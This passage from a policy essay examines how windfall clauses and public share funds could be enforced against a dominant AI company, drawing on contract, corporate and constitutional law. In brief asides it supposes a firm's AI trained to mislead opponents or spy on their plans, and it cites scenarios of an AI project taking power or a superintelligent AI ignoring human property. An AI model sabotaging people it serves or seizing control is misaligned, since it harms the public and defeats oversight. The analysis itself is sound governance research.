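A firm might also arrange to owe very little, for example by recording its profits in a related company that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they are. That works within a single corporate group but not when the same investors own several separate companies. Suppose a firm with a profit of 2 percent of GWP splits into four equal companies, all still bound by the clause. On 2025 figures, the original firm would have owed $245 billion, but the four companies would owe less than $19 billion in total because none would reach the 20 percent bracket. To prevent this, the contract would have to keep adding their profits together after the split.

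A firm could also pay its profits to shareholders before the distributor collects. Delaware companies can generally pay dividends only out of their surplus, which is roughly what remains after their debts, and English companies can pay them only out of profits. These rules help protect existing debts. Before the windfall, however, the firm has only a possible future debt, which its directors could value at very little. They might therefore be able to legally pay a large dividend that left the firm much less able to keep its promise.

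Selling the AI to a company that has not signed is a more serious threat. O'Keefe and colleagues answer with an example in which the clause takes two-thirds of the value of a firm's AI assets. If the assets are worth $3 trillion, shareholders keep $1 trillion. The sale price would count as profit, so the clause would take two-thirds of that too. Shareholders would keep only $900 billion from a $2.7 trillion sale, so they would have no reason to accept less than the full value.

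Under the rates in the same report, the clause takes a smaller share of the price in an early sale than it would of later profits, contrary to what this argument assumes. Consider a firm with a 3 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year, starting in five years. At a 10 percent discount rate, that chance is worth about $1.02 trillion today, and the distributor can expect about $100 billion of it. If the firm sells now for that full $1.02 trillion, nearly all of the money falls in the 1 percent bracket, and the distributor gets about $9 billion. Shareholders gain $91 billion even though the buyer pays no more than the assets are worth.

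A spin-off doesn't need a buyer, because the firm moves its AI into a new company and gives that company's shares to its own shareholders. Under American accounting rules this normally produces no profit, so the distributor would get nothing. In the earlier example, shareholders would keep all $3 trillion of assets instead of $1 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues expect directors' duties to shareholders to discourage a cheap sale, but the same duties would give directors a reason to favour a spin-off.

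Courts can reverse some transfers that a company makes to cheat its creditors. In 2013 a New York bankruptcy court found that the oil company Kerr-McGee had moved its valuable oil and gas business out of a company and left that company with decades of environmental liabilities. Kerr-McGee's new owner, Anadarko, agreed the next year to pay $5.15 billion. A court could be just as suspicious of a spin-off shortly before a windfall.

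A sale at a fair price to a good-faith buyer is much harder to undo, and English courts will not order a firm to break its contract with such a buyer. If the sale took place before anyone knew what the AI would earn, the distributor would also struggle to prove that the firm meant to cheat.

The contract should therefore prevent the firm from transferring its AI to anyone not bound by the promise. Because English courts tend to read duties of good faith narrowly, *England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends stating the contract's purpose at the start and banning specific transactions. The contract could require the firm to give notice before transferring any rights in its AI, so that the distributor could ask a court to stop the transfer. It could also require every buyer or spun-off company to sign the clause. Or it could give the distributor a registered claim on the AI, like a bank's mortgage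 on a house, so that no buyer could claim not to have known about it. The firm's lenders would probably object, since they would want that security for themselves.

No clause can stop people from leaving to start another company. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and OpenAI's profit cap did not apply to their new company. California, where both companies are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining or starting a competitor.

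Competition law might give developers another way out of their promises. If they publicly urged one another to sign, the British competition authority could decide that they were acting together to restrict competition, which would make the promises void. *England & Wales & Windfalls* considers this unlikely, but notes that a firm facing an enormous bill might gladly accept a fine to be released from its promise. The maximum fine is 10 percent of worldwide turnover. The risk seems greater for the clause that Bova and colleagues propose, because it takes effect only when all rivals have joined and is therefore openly an arrangement between competitors. Developers could ask the authority for its opinion before they sign.

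### Who can sue, and who can release the firm

The distributor is the obvious claimant, but it could agree to release the firm, because the two parties to a contract can usually change it. Outsiders can prevent this only if they have rights of their own. McCormick explains that Delaware law recognises such rights if the parties intended to benefit the outsider, either as a gift or to meet an existing obligation, and doing so was an important part of their purpose in making the contract. But the contract can limit these rights, exclude them or set when they become fixed. Until then, the parties can change or cancel the outsider's benefit without the outsider's consent.

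If every person on Earth had fixed rights from the day of signing, the clause would be very hard to cancel, but no firm is likely to accept eight billion possible plaintiffs. Letting a few independent organisations sue and veto changes would be more realistic. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a similar idea from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, who proposed "contract plaintiffs" with the right to monitor a charity and sue its managers. A windfall clause could give such plaintiffs rights against the firm as well. They would need money long before any windfall arrived, so the firm should provide some when it signs. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that the firm could pay the distributor's legal fees.

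If the distributor is a charity, a state attorney general can supervise it. The charity's claim against the firm is a charitable asset, and the attorney general could sue the charity's managers for giving it up for too little. But attorneys general usually could not demand payment from the firm themselves unless their state had its own agreement with the firm, as California has had with OpenAI since 2025. O'Keefe and colleagues note that attorneys general also have little incentive to pursue such cases.

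### Whether a share levy takes private property

A compulsory levy avoids most of these problems because it does not depend on a promise, but the owners would probably challenge it in court. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a government acquisition of AI shares could face this objection. If a court agreed, the government would have to pay roughly what the shares were worth, or about $7 trillion for the fund that Senator Sanders has proposed. The public would then gain votes but no net wealth.

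The owners could point to *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, a 2015 Supreme Court case. The government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop to keep prices stable. The Court ruled that this was a taking, even though the growers could receive some of the money if the government sold the raisins. AI companies could argue that they too would be surrendering specific property, with voting rights attached, and not just paying money.

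The government would reply that the levy is a tax, as the bill calls it. Every tax takes property without compensation, and courts have almost never treated one as a taking. Existing shareholders would also keep their shares, since the company would create new ones for the public. But the Supreme Court considers how a measure works as well as what Congress calls it, and a demand for half of a company's shares is very unusual for a tax. The government's argument would be stronger if companies could choose to pay in cash, but then the public might not get the votes that come with shares.

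Calling the levy a tax creates another problem. The Constitution requires Congress to divide "direct" taxes, such as taxes on land, among the states by population, though taxes on income are exempt. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on American shareholders' portion of the undistributed profits of foreign companies, but it did not decide whether Congress could tax wealth in the same way. The government could describe the Sanders levy as a charge for doing business as an AI company, which would not have to be divided, but opponents would call it a tax on owning such a company. A yearly tax on profits, payable in shares, would probably be safer.

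If the government won this argument, controllers would have more reason to worry about trading power for a protected share of the profits, because a later Congress could take that share too and call it a tax. A contract with the government would offer some protection. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable to savings institutions after Congress changed the law and broke promises that regulators had made to them. But courts do not readily assume that a government has given up its power to tax, so the contract would have to say so very clearly. Even then, a controller who won in court could expect compensation but would probably not regain control.

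## Arrangements for a firm that courts cannot compel

A judgment matters only if the firm obeys it or the authorities can seize its property. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a firm owing a windfall would, by definition, be one of the most powerful actors in the world. It might defeat every lawsuit, find unexpected gaps in the contract, or bribe and threaten judges, witnesses, lawmakers and police. Paying would reduce its power a little, but under the illustrative rates a firm with an annual profit of $5 trillion would still keep about $4.5 trillion.

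### Safeguards for a lawsuit

The contract could name courts with a wide reach and a good record of enforcing their judgments, which helps as long as the firm keeps property where those courts have influence. Otherwise, a judgment can achieve little. After Argentina defaulted on its bonds in 2001, several hedge funds won their cases in New York but could collect almost nothing for years. In 2012 one of them persuaded a court in Ghana to hold an Argentine navy ship, but an international tribunal ordered its release. Argentina settled in 2016, when a new government wanted to borrow abroad again and the New York court's orders stood in its way. A company has no sovereign immunity, but a very powerful one might be just as hard to collect from unless it also wanted something from the other party.

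O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest giving the distributor a stake in the firm. Directors would then owe it the same duties they owe other shareholders, and if they paid a dividend on a class of shares, they would have to include the distributor's shares in that class. But the proposed shares would carry no votes, so if the directors ignored the distributor's rights, it would still have to go to court.

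Having the firm pay the distributor's legal fees would help the distributor sustain a long case against a much richer opponent, though no amount of funding would help if the firm had bribed the judge. The firm should put the money in an independent account when it signs, because a firm that refuses to pay $488 billion is unlikely to fund the lawsuit against it.

The most unusual suggestion is to give distributors access to any AI that could help the firm in court. If the firm's system can search millions of documents and anticipate every argument, human lawyers without a similar system may have no chance. But the firm would be supplying its opponents' legal adviser, so it could provide a weaker version, read the distributors' plans on its own servers, or train the system to overlook the best arguments. Distributors would be safer if an independent laboratory held and tested a copy, or if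 they used a competitor's AI, provided there is still a competitor of similar quality. Even with an excellent legal adviser, they could win a case and still be unable to collect the money.

### Promises that enforce themselves

If no court can make the firm pay, it will pay only when paying is in its interest. Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, analyses agreements that no outsider enforces. In such an agreement, each party leaves if and only if it gains more by stopping now than it can expect to gain by continuing.

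Let T be the payment the firm owes each year, and R the yearly benefit it would lose by breaking its promise, after subtracting the payment. d is the weight the firm gives to next year's money compared with this year's. A firm that stops paying saves T now and loses R in every later year. Those losses are worth R × (d + d² + d³ + …), so the firm keeps paying as long as

R × d ÷ (1 − d) ≥ T

Suppose the payment is 20 and d is 0.9. If R is 5, the firm would lose 45 to save 20, so it pays. If R is 2, it would lose only 18, so it stops paying.

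R is what remains after the payment, so a firm with an R of 5 gets 25 a year from keeping its promise and pays 20. The total yearly benefit has to be at least T ÷ d, or about 22. A promise is self-enforcing only if keeping it is worth more to the firm than it costs, which severely limits how much anyone can collect this way. The firm that owes $488 billion a year would have to lose at least $542 billion a year, or nearly 11 percent of its profit, if it stopped paying.

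Others may still be able to penalize a firm that courts cannot compel. The European Union produces more than a sixth of the world's output, so a ban on the firm's sales there could cost it more than a sixth of its profits, if those are spread roughly in line with output. Customers can have a similar effect by refusing to buy again. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argue that the fear of losing repeat purchases may be the cheapest way to make a seller keep its word. The firm may also need chips, electricity and land that others could withhold.

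A firm that courts cannot compel may still need them. The economists Anderson and Young point out that a ruling elite can benefit from obedient judges and still want reliable contracts in international trade, because trade brings in money. An AI firm might likewise want courts to protect its own contracts and patents. But it would prefer courts that did this and ignored the distributor's claims, and a powerful firm might get such courts.

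All these sources of R could shrink as AI improves. A firm whose machines can design chips, build power plants and produce most goods has less need of suppliers and customers. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario, which it calls speculative but plausible, in which a project quickly automates more than 99 percent of the economy, builds an army and disarms every other military power. After that, the project would share power only if it chose to.

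The firm might stop paying long before it became independent. Suppose it has an R of 5 but thinks there is a 30 percent chance each year that it will stop needing anyone else. The benefits it expects from continuing to pay are then worth about 8.5 instead of 45, so it stops paying at once.

Others must also be willing to carry out the punishment. A country whose hospitals and power grid run on the firm's AI would hurt itself by banning that AI, and every country would prefer that others impose the ban. Governments could threaten a ban more believably if they had a second supplier, which is another reason to reach an agreement while several developers are still competing.

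The firm could make its promise more reliable by leaving a deposit with an independent body, which would keep the money if the firm stopped paying. In the example with an R of 2, a deposit of 2 would close the gap between 18 and 20. But if others had nothing to withhold, the deposit would have to be 200, the value of all the payments together, so the firm would be paying everything in advance.

### Paying in shares before the windfall

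Economic theory gives another reason to pay early. Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, studies a relationship in which only one side can break the current agreement. In the most efficient arrangements that this side will keep, the terms eventually become as favourable to it as possible. A firm that can walk away should therefore pay more at the beginning and less later. The windfall clause does the opposite, since it requires almost nothing at first and the most when the firm is strongest.

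If a firm instead gives a public fund 5 percent of its shares today, it never has to hand over hundreds of billions of dollars in cash just after becoming dominant. The fund can also sell some of the shares and buy other assets while markets and courts still work. But the fund may receive less if the firm is enormously successful. If the firm with a $5 trillion profit paid it all out, 5 percent would bring in $250 billion a year, about half of what the windfall clause would require.

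Early shares don't remove the need for trust, because the firm's directors can still make them less valuable.

They could do this by issuing more shares. Suppose the fund owns 5 non-voting shares out of 100, and the directors issue another 100 to other people. The fund's holding falls to 2.5 percent. Whether it loses money depends on the price. If the company was worth $1 trillion and the buyers paid $1 trillion, it is now worth $2 trillion and the fund's shares are still worth $50 billion. If insiders received the new shares for nothing, the fund has lost $25 billion.

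The fund could have a right to buy 5 percent of any new issue, but in this case it would need $50 billion in cash. A right to free extra shares, like the one in the Sanders bill, would make it expensive for the company to raise capital. A ban on the company selling new shares below an independently assessed price is cheaper and would protect the value of the stake, though not its percentage. The fund would also need a right to reject new classes of shares that get paid before its own. Delaware law gives even non-voting shareholders a vote when a company changes the rights of their class, but creating a new class ahead of theirs usually doesn't count.

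Directors could also withhold dividends. Alphabet paid its first dividend in 2024, twenty years after Google's stock market listing. Its shareholders still did very well because they could sell their shares at a much higher price, but buyers pay such prices only if they expect to receive money eventually. A controller who wanted to spend everything on more machines might never pay a dividend. The contract could require the company to pay out a minimum share of its profit and to make up any missed payment before other shareholders get anything. This would leave less money to reinvest, so a young company might accept the rule only from the year its profit reached a certain level.

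The directors' third option is to move the profits to another company. Suppose the founders own 60 percent of the AI company and all of a second company. Of every $100 in profit the AI company pays out, they receive $60 and the fund receives $5. If the AI company sells its services to the second company so cheaply that the profit appears there instead, the founders receive the full $100. To prevent this, people with no interest in either company should have to approve such deals. The fund could also have a right to the same percentage of any company that receives the technology, and a right to sell its shares at the same price whenever the founders sell theirs.

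Governments that privatise companies often keep a "golden share", a share that lets its owner block certain decisions. *Government Control of Privatized Firms* (Bortolotti and Faccio, 2008) found that governments in OECD countries still controlled 62.4 percent of privatised firms at the end of 2000. In common-law countries such as Britain, they typically did so through golden shares rather than large holdings. A public fund could similarly own 5 percent of an AI company without ordinary votes, plus one golden share that lets it block cheap share issues and transfers of the technology, which could reduce the value of its stake. The fund would have no say in how the company uses its AI.

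A golden share also needs someone to enforce it. Governments that hold golden shares have their own police and courts, which a charity or a fund for all humanity would lack.

### Shares that create their own defenders

If enough people own shares, they might protect one another's property through politics. *Machiavellian Privatization* (Biais and Perotti, 2002) models a right-wing government that sells state companies partly to win elections. Middle-income voters in the model would normally support a left-wing party that promises redistribution, but if they own enough shares, they vote against it because its policies would reduce the shares' value.

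Suppose the left-wing programme would give each voter $2,000 in benefits but lower share prices by 20 percent. A voter with $5,000 in shares would lose $1,000 on them and still support the programme, while one with $20,000 in shares would lose $4,000 and oppose it. Support would turn to opposition at a shareholding of $10,000. If society were more unequal and the programme offered $6,000, that threshold would rise to $30,000.

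Governments generally can't reserve shares in a large sale for particular voters, so they set the price low enough for ordinary people to buy. In *Machiavellian Underpricing*, an earlier version of their paper, Biais and Perotti explain why a government might even give the shares away. People who expect few others to buy also expect the left-wing party to win and the shares to fall, so they don't buy either, a problem the government avoids by making the shares free.

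Margaret Thatcher's government sold half of British Telecom to more than two million people in 1984, and the partly paid shares nearly doubled in price on the first day. The Labour Party later dropped its plans to renationalise the company. Wide share ownership may have contributed to that decision, though the party had many other reasons to change its policies. Any such effect can fade as people sell their shares. Individuals owned 28 percent of the British stock market by value in 1981 but little more than a tenth by 2022, despite the privatisations in between.

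In the model, the government cannot change enough votes if insiders demand most of the shares or if inequality is extreme, and full automation could bring both. The 5 percent of OpenAI discussed in 2026 was worth about $125 for each American, so a 20 percent fall in its value would cost each person $25 and probably influence very few votes. A $7 trillion fund would be worth about $20,000 per person and could influence many votes if people owned the shares personally.

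Russia's privatisation shows how insiders can defeat a plan to spread ownership among the public. The government gave nearly every citizen a voucher in 1992, but *Opportunistic privatization* (2023) describes how managers and former Soviet officials acquired many of the most valuable assets for a fraction of their worth. The paper cites research on the "loans-for-shares" auctions of the mid-1990s, which were meant to secure bankers' support for Boris Yeltsin's re-election. The oil producer Yukos was sold this way, and few ordinary Russians owned shares in it when the state broke it up after 2003.

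In Biais and Perotti's model, wide ownership protects companies from governments. This could reassure a controller who has accepted a protected share of the profits and worries that a later legislature will take it. Wide ownership does less for citizens whose company has stopped paying them. They could vote for politicians who promise to act against the company, but the government would still need the power to do so.

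### Opening AI companies to the whole world

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) extends the idea to investors everywhere. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people, pension funds and governments could buy their shares. Even rival powers could hold shares, perhaps up to 20 percent per country. The host government would keep its power to regulate the companies but would promise not to nationalise them, impose special punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell.

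Bostrom expects AI companies to be tempting targets for confiscation because they could make enormous profits while employing few people, and the public might blame them for mass unemployment. If influential people in many countries owned shares, they would have a personal reason to oppose confiscation. Multinational companies already invite prominent local families to invest for this reason when they build expensive projects in countries with weak courts.

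The proposal relies on existing company and property law, so it could start quickly. It would also be less unequal than an AI project owned equally by all Americans. Bostrom estimates that such a project would score about 0.96 on the Gini index of inequality, where 1 means that one person owns everything, because it would exclude almost 96 percent of humanity. Global share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would still have very little influence.

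Wide ownership need not mean shared control. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If a company issued 900, 90 and 10 of them respectively, the holders of the 10 shares in the top class would own 1 percent of the company and have 85 percent of the votes. Bostrom would like votes as well as profits to be widely spread, but founders could open ownership of their companies to the whole world without giving up control.

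Several measures would make confiscation harder in practice. Companies could keep data centres and copies of their models in different countries, and treaties could protect foreign investors. Bostrom also suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys to the data centres. Suppose nine countries each have a key, and the machines run only while at least four keep sending approval. Shutting the machines down would then require six countries to withhold approval.

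Bostrom designed the keys mainly to stop the American government from seizing a company. The same countries could use them against a company that stopped paying its shareholders, which would raise R in the condition above. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, consider a more direct version, in which citizens own machines and control their off switches. People who can no longer strike by withholding their labour could withhold equipment instead. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that badly designed switches on critical infrastructure would be extremely dangerous. Hackers could misuse the switches. A company could also quietly build data centres without them, so the keys would work only if inspectors could find nearly all of the company's computing power.

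Bostrom is not highly confident in the plan and presents it so that others can compare it with the alternatives. He intends it mainly for the period before full superintelligence, when a coup could leave investors with worthless shares.

### Whether anyone would still respect ownership

A recent debate concerns what happens to property after that point. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) predicts that full automation will probably keep increasing inequality, until the descendants of today's most patient AI investors control whole galaxies. The prediction assumes that people and machines will still respect shares bought in the 2020s.

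*On owning galaxies*, an online essay, rejects that assumption. It argues that property always depends on force, and that the Aztecs lost their gold once a stronger army wanted it. A chief executive with an AI loyal only to him would be unlikely to resign just because the board had a legal right to dismiss him. A superintelligent AI with its own goals would also have little reason to respect human records of who owns what.

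The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a company's AI will more likely follow published rules than one person's orders. A chief executive who wanted to change those rules secretly would have to replace the staff who train the models and keep everyone else from noticing for months. Several OpenAI safety researchers left and founded competitors, which suggests that such staff are not easy to control. Alexander also thinks most executives would rather become trillionaires than risk prison. If the AI follows its rules, the existing economy could continue simply because its owners want it to and nobody has time to replace it.

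This is a good argument against a lone conspirator but, as another commenter pointed out, a weaker one against a company whose owners and managers agree to stop paying outsiders. They could order the AI to do something that benefits them all without deceiving their staff about whom it obeys.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi suggests that even the strong have reason to leave other people's property alone, since every owner has to fear being next if taking it becomes normal. In AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he argues that AI systems with property of their own would not rob humans, because doing so would damage a system that is extremely valuable to them.

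When property is taken from a clearly separate group, other owners have little fear of being next. British settlers took nearly all the land of the Aboriginal Tasmanians in the early nineteenth century, and most of the Tasmanians died, but the settlers' own property remained secure. An AI company could similarly cancel a special class of public shares without alarming its other investors. A public fund would be safer if it held the same class of shares as the founders and largest investors, because cancelling its rights would then threaten theirs.

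Owners can also lose their position even if nobody takes their property. Zvi Mowshowitz asks in *Dos Capital* why humans should expect to keep most of the world's capital if AI systems are allowed to own some too, since the AI systems would invest it better. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* quotes a comparison with landowning aristocracies, which owned almost all the capital before the Industrial Revolution and lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years. Many kept their estates, but other people's new wealth grew much faster. A fund's share of total wealth could shrink in the same way if it reinvested too little or owned only one company.

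Trammell and Ho give the more hopeful example of rich countries, which already support many people whose work has little market value, especially the elderly. This support need not end when machines do all the work. If one wealthy person evades taxes, the others pay for the courts that punish him, because they would be punished too if they refused. Trammell and Ho warn, however, that a shock or a new deal among the wealthy could end the arrangement. Pensions are also protected because the elderly vote in large numbers and most younger people expect to grow old, and a fully automated economy might not provide such protection.

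These arrangements all depend on who controls law enforcement. Today a court can usually find human officers to carry out its orders. If an AI company supplies the systems that replace those officers, and can update them remotely, a court that orders the company to pay may be relying on the company's own systems to collect the money. A government would therefore need to control these systems, and every change to them, before it could expect to enforce a windfall clause against their supplier.
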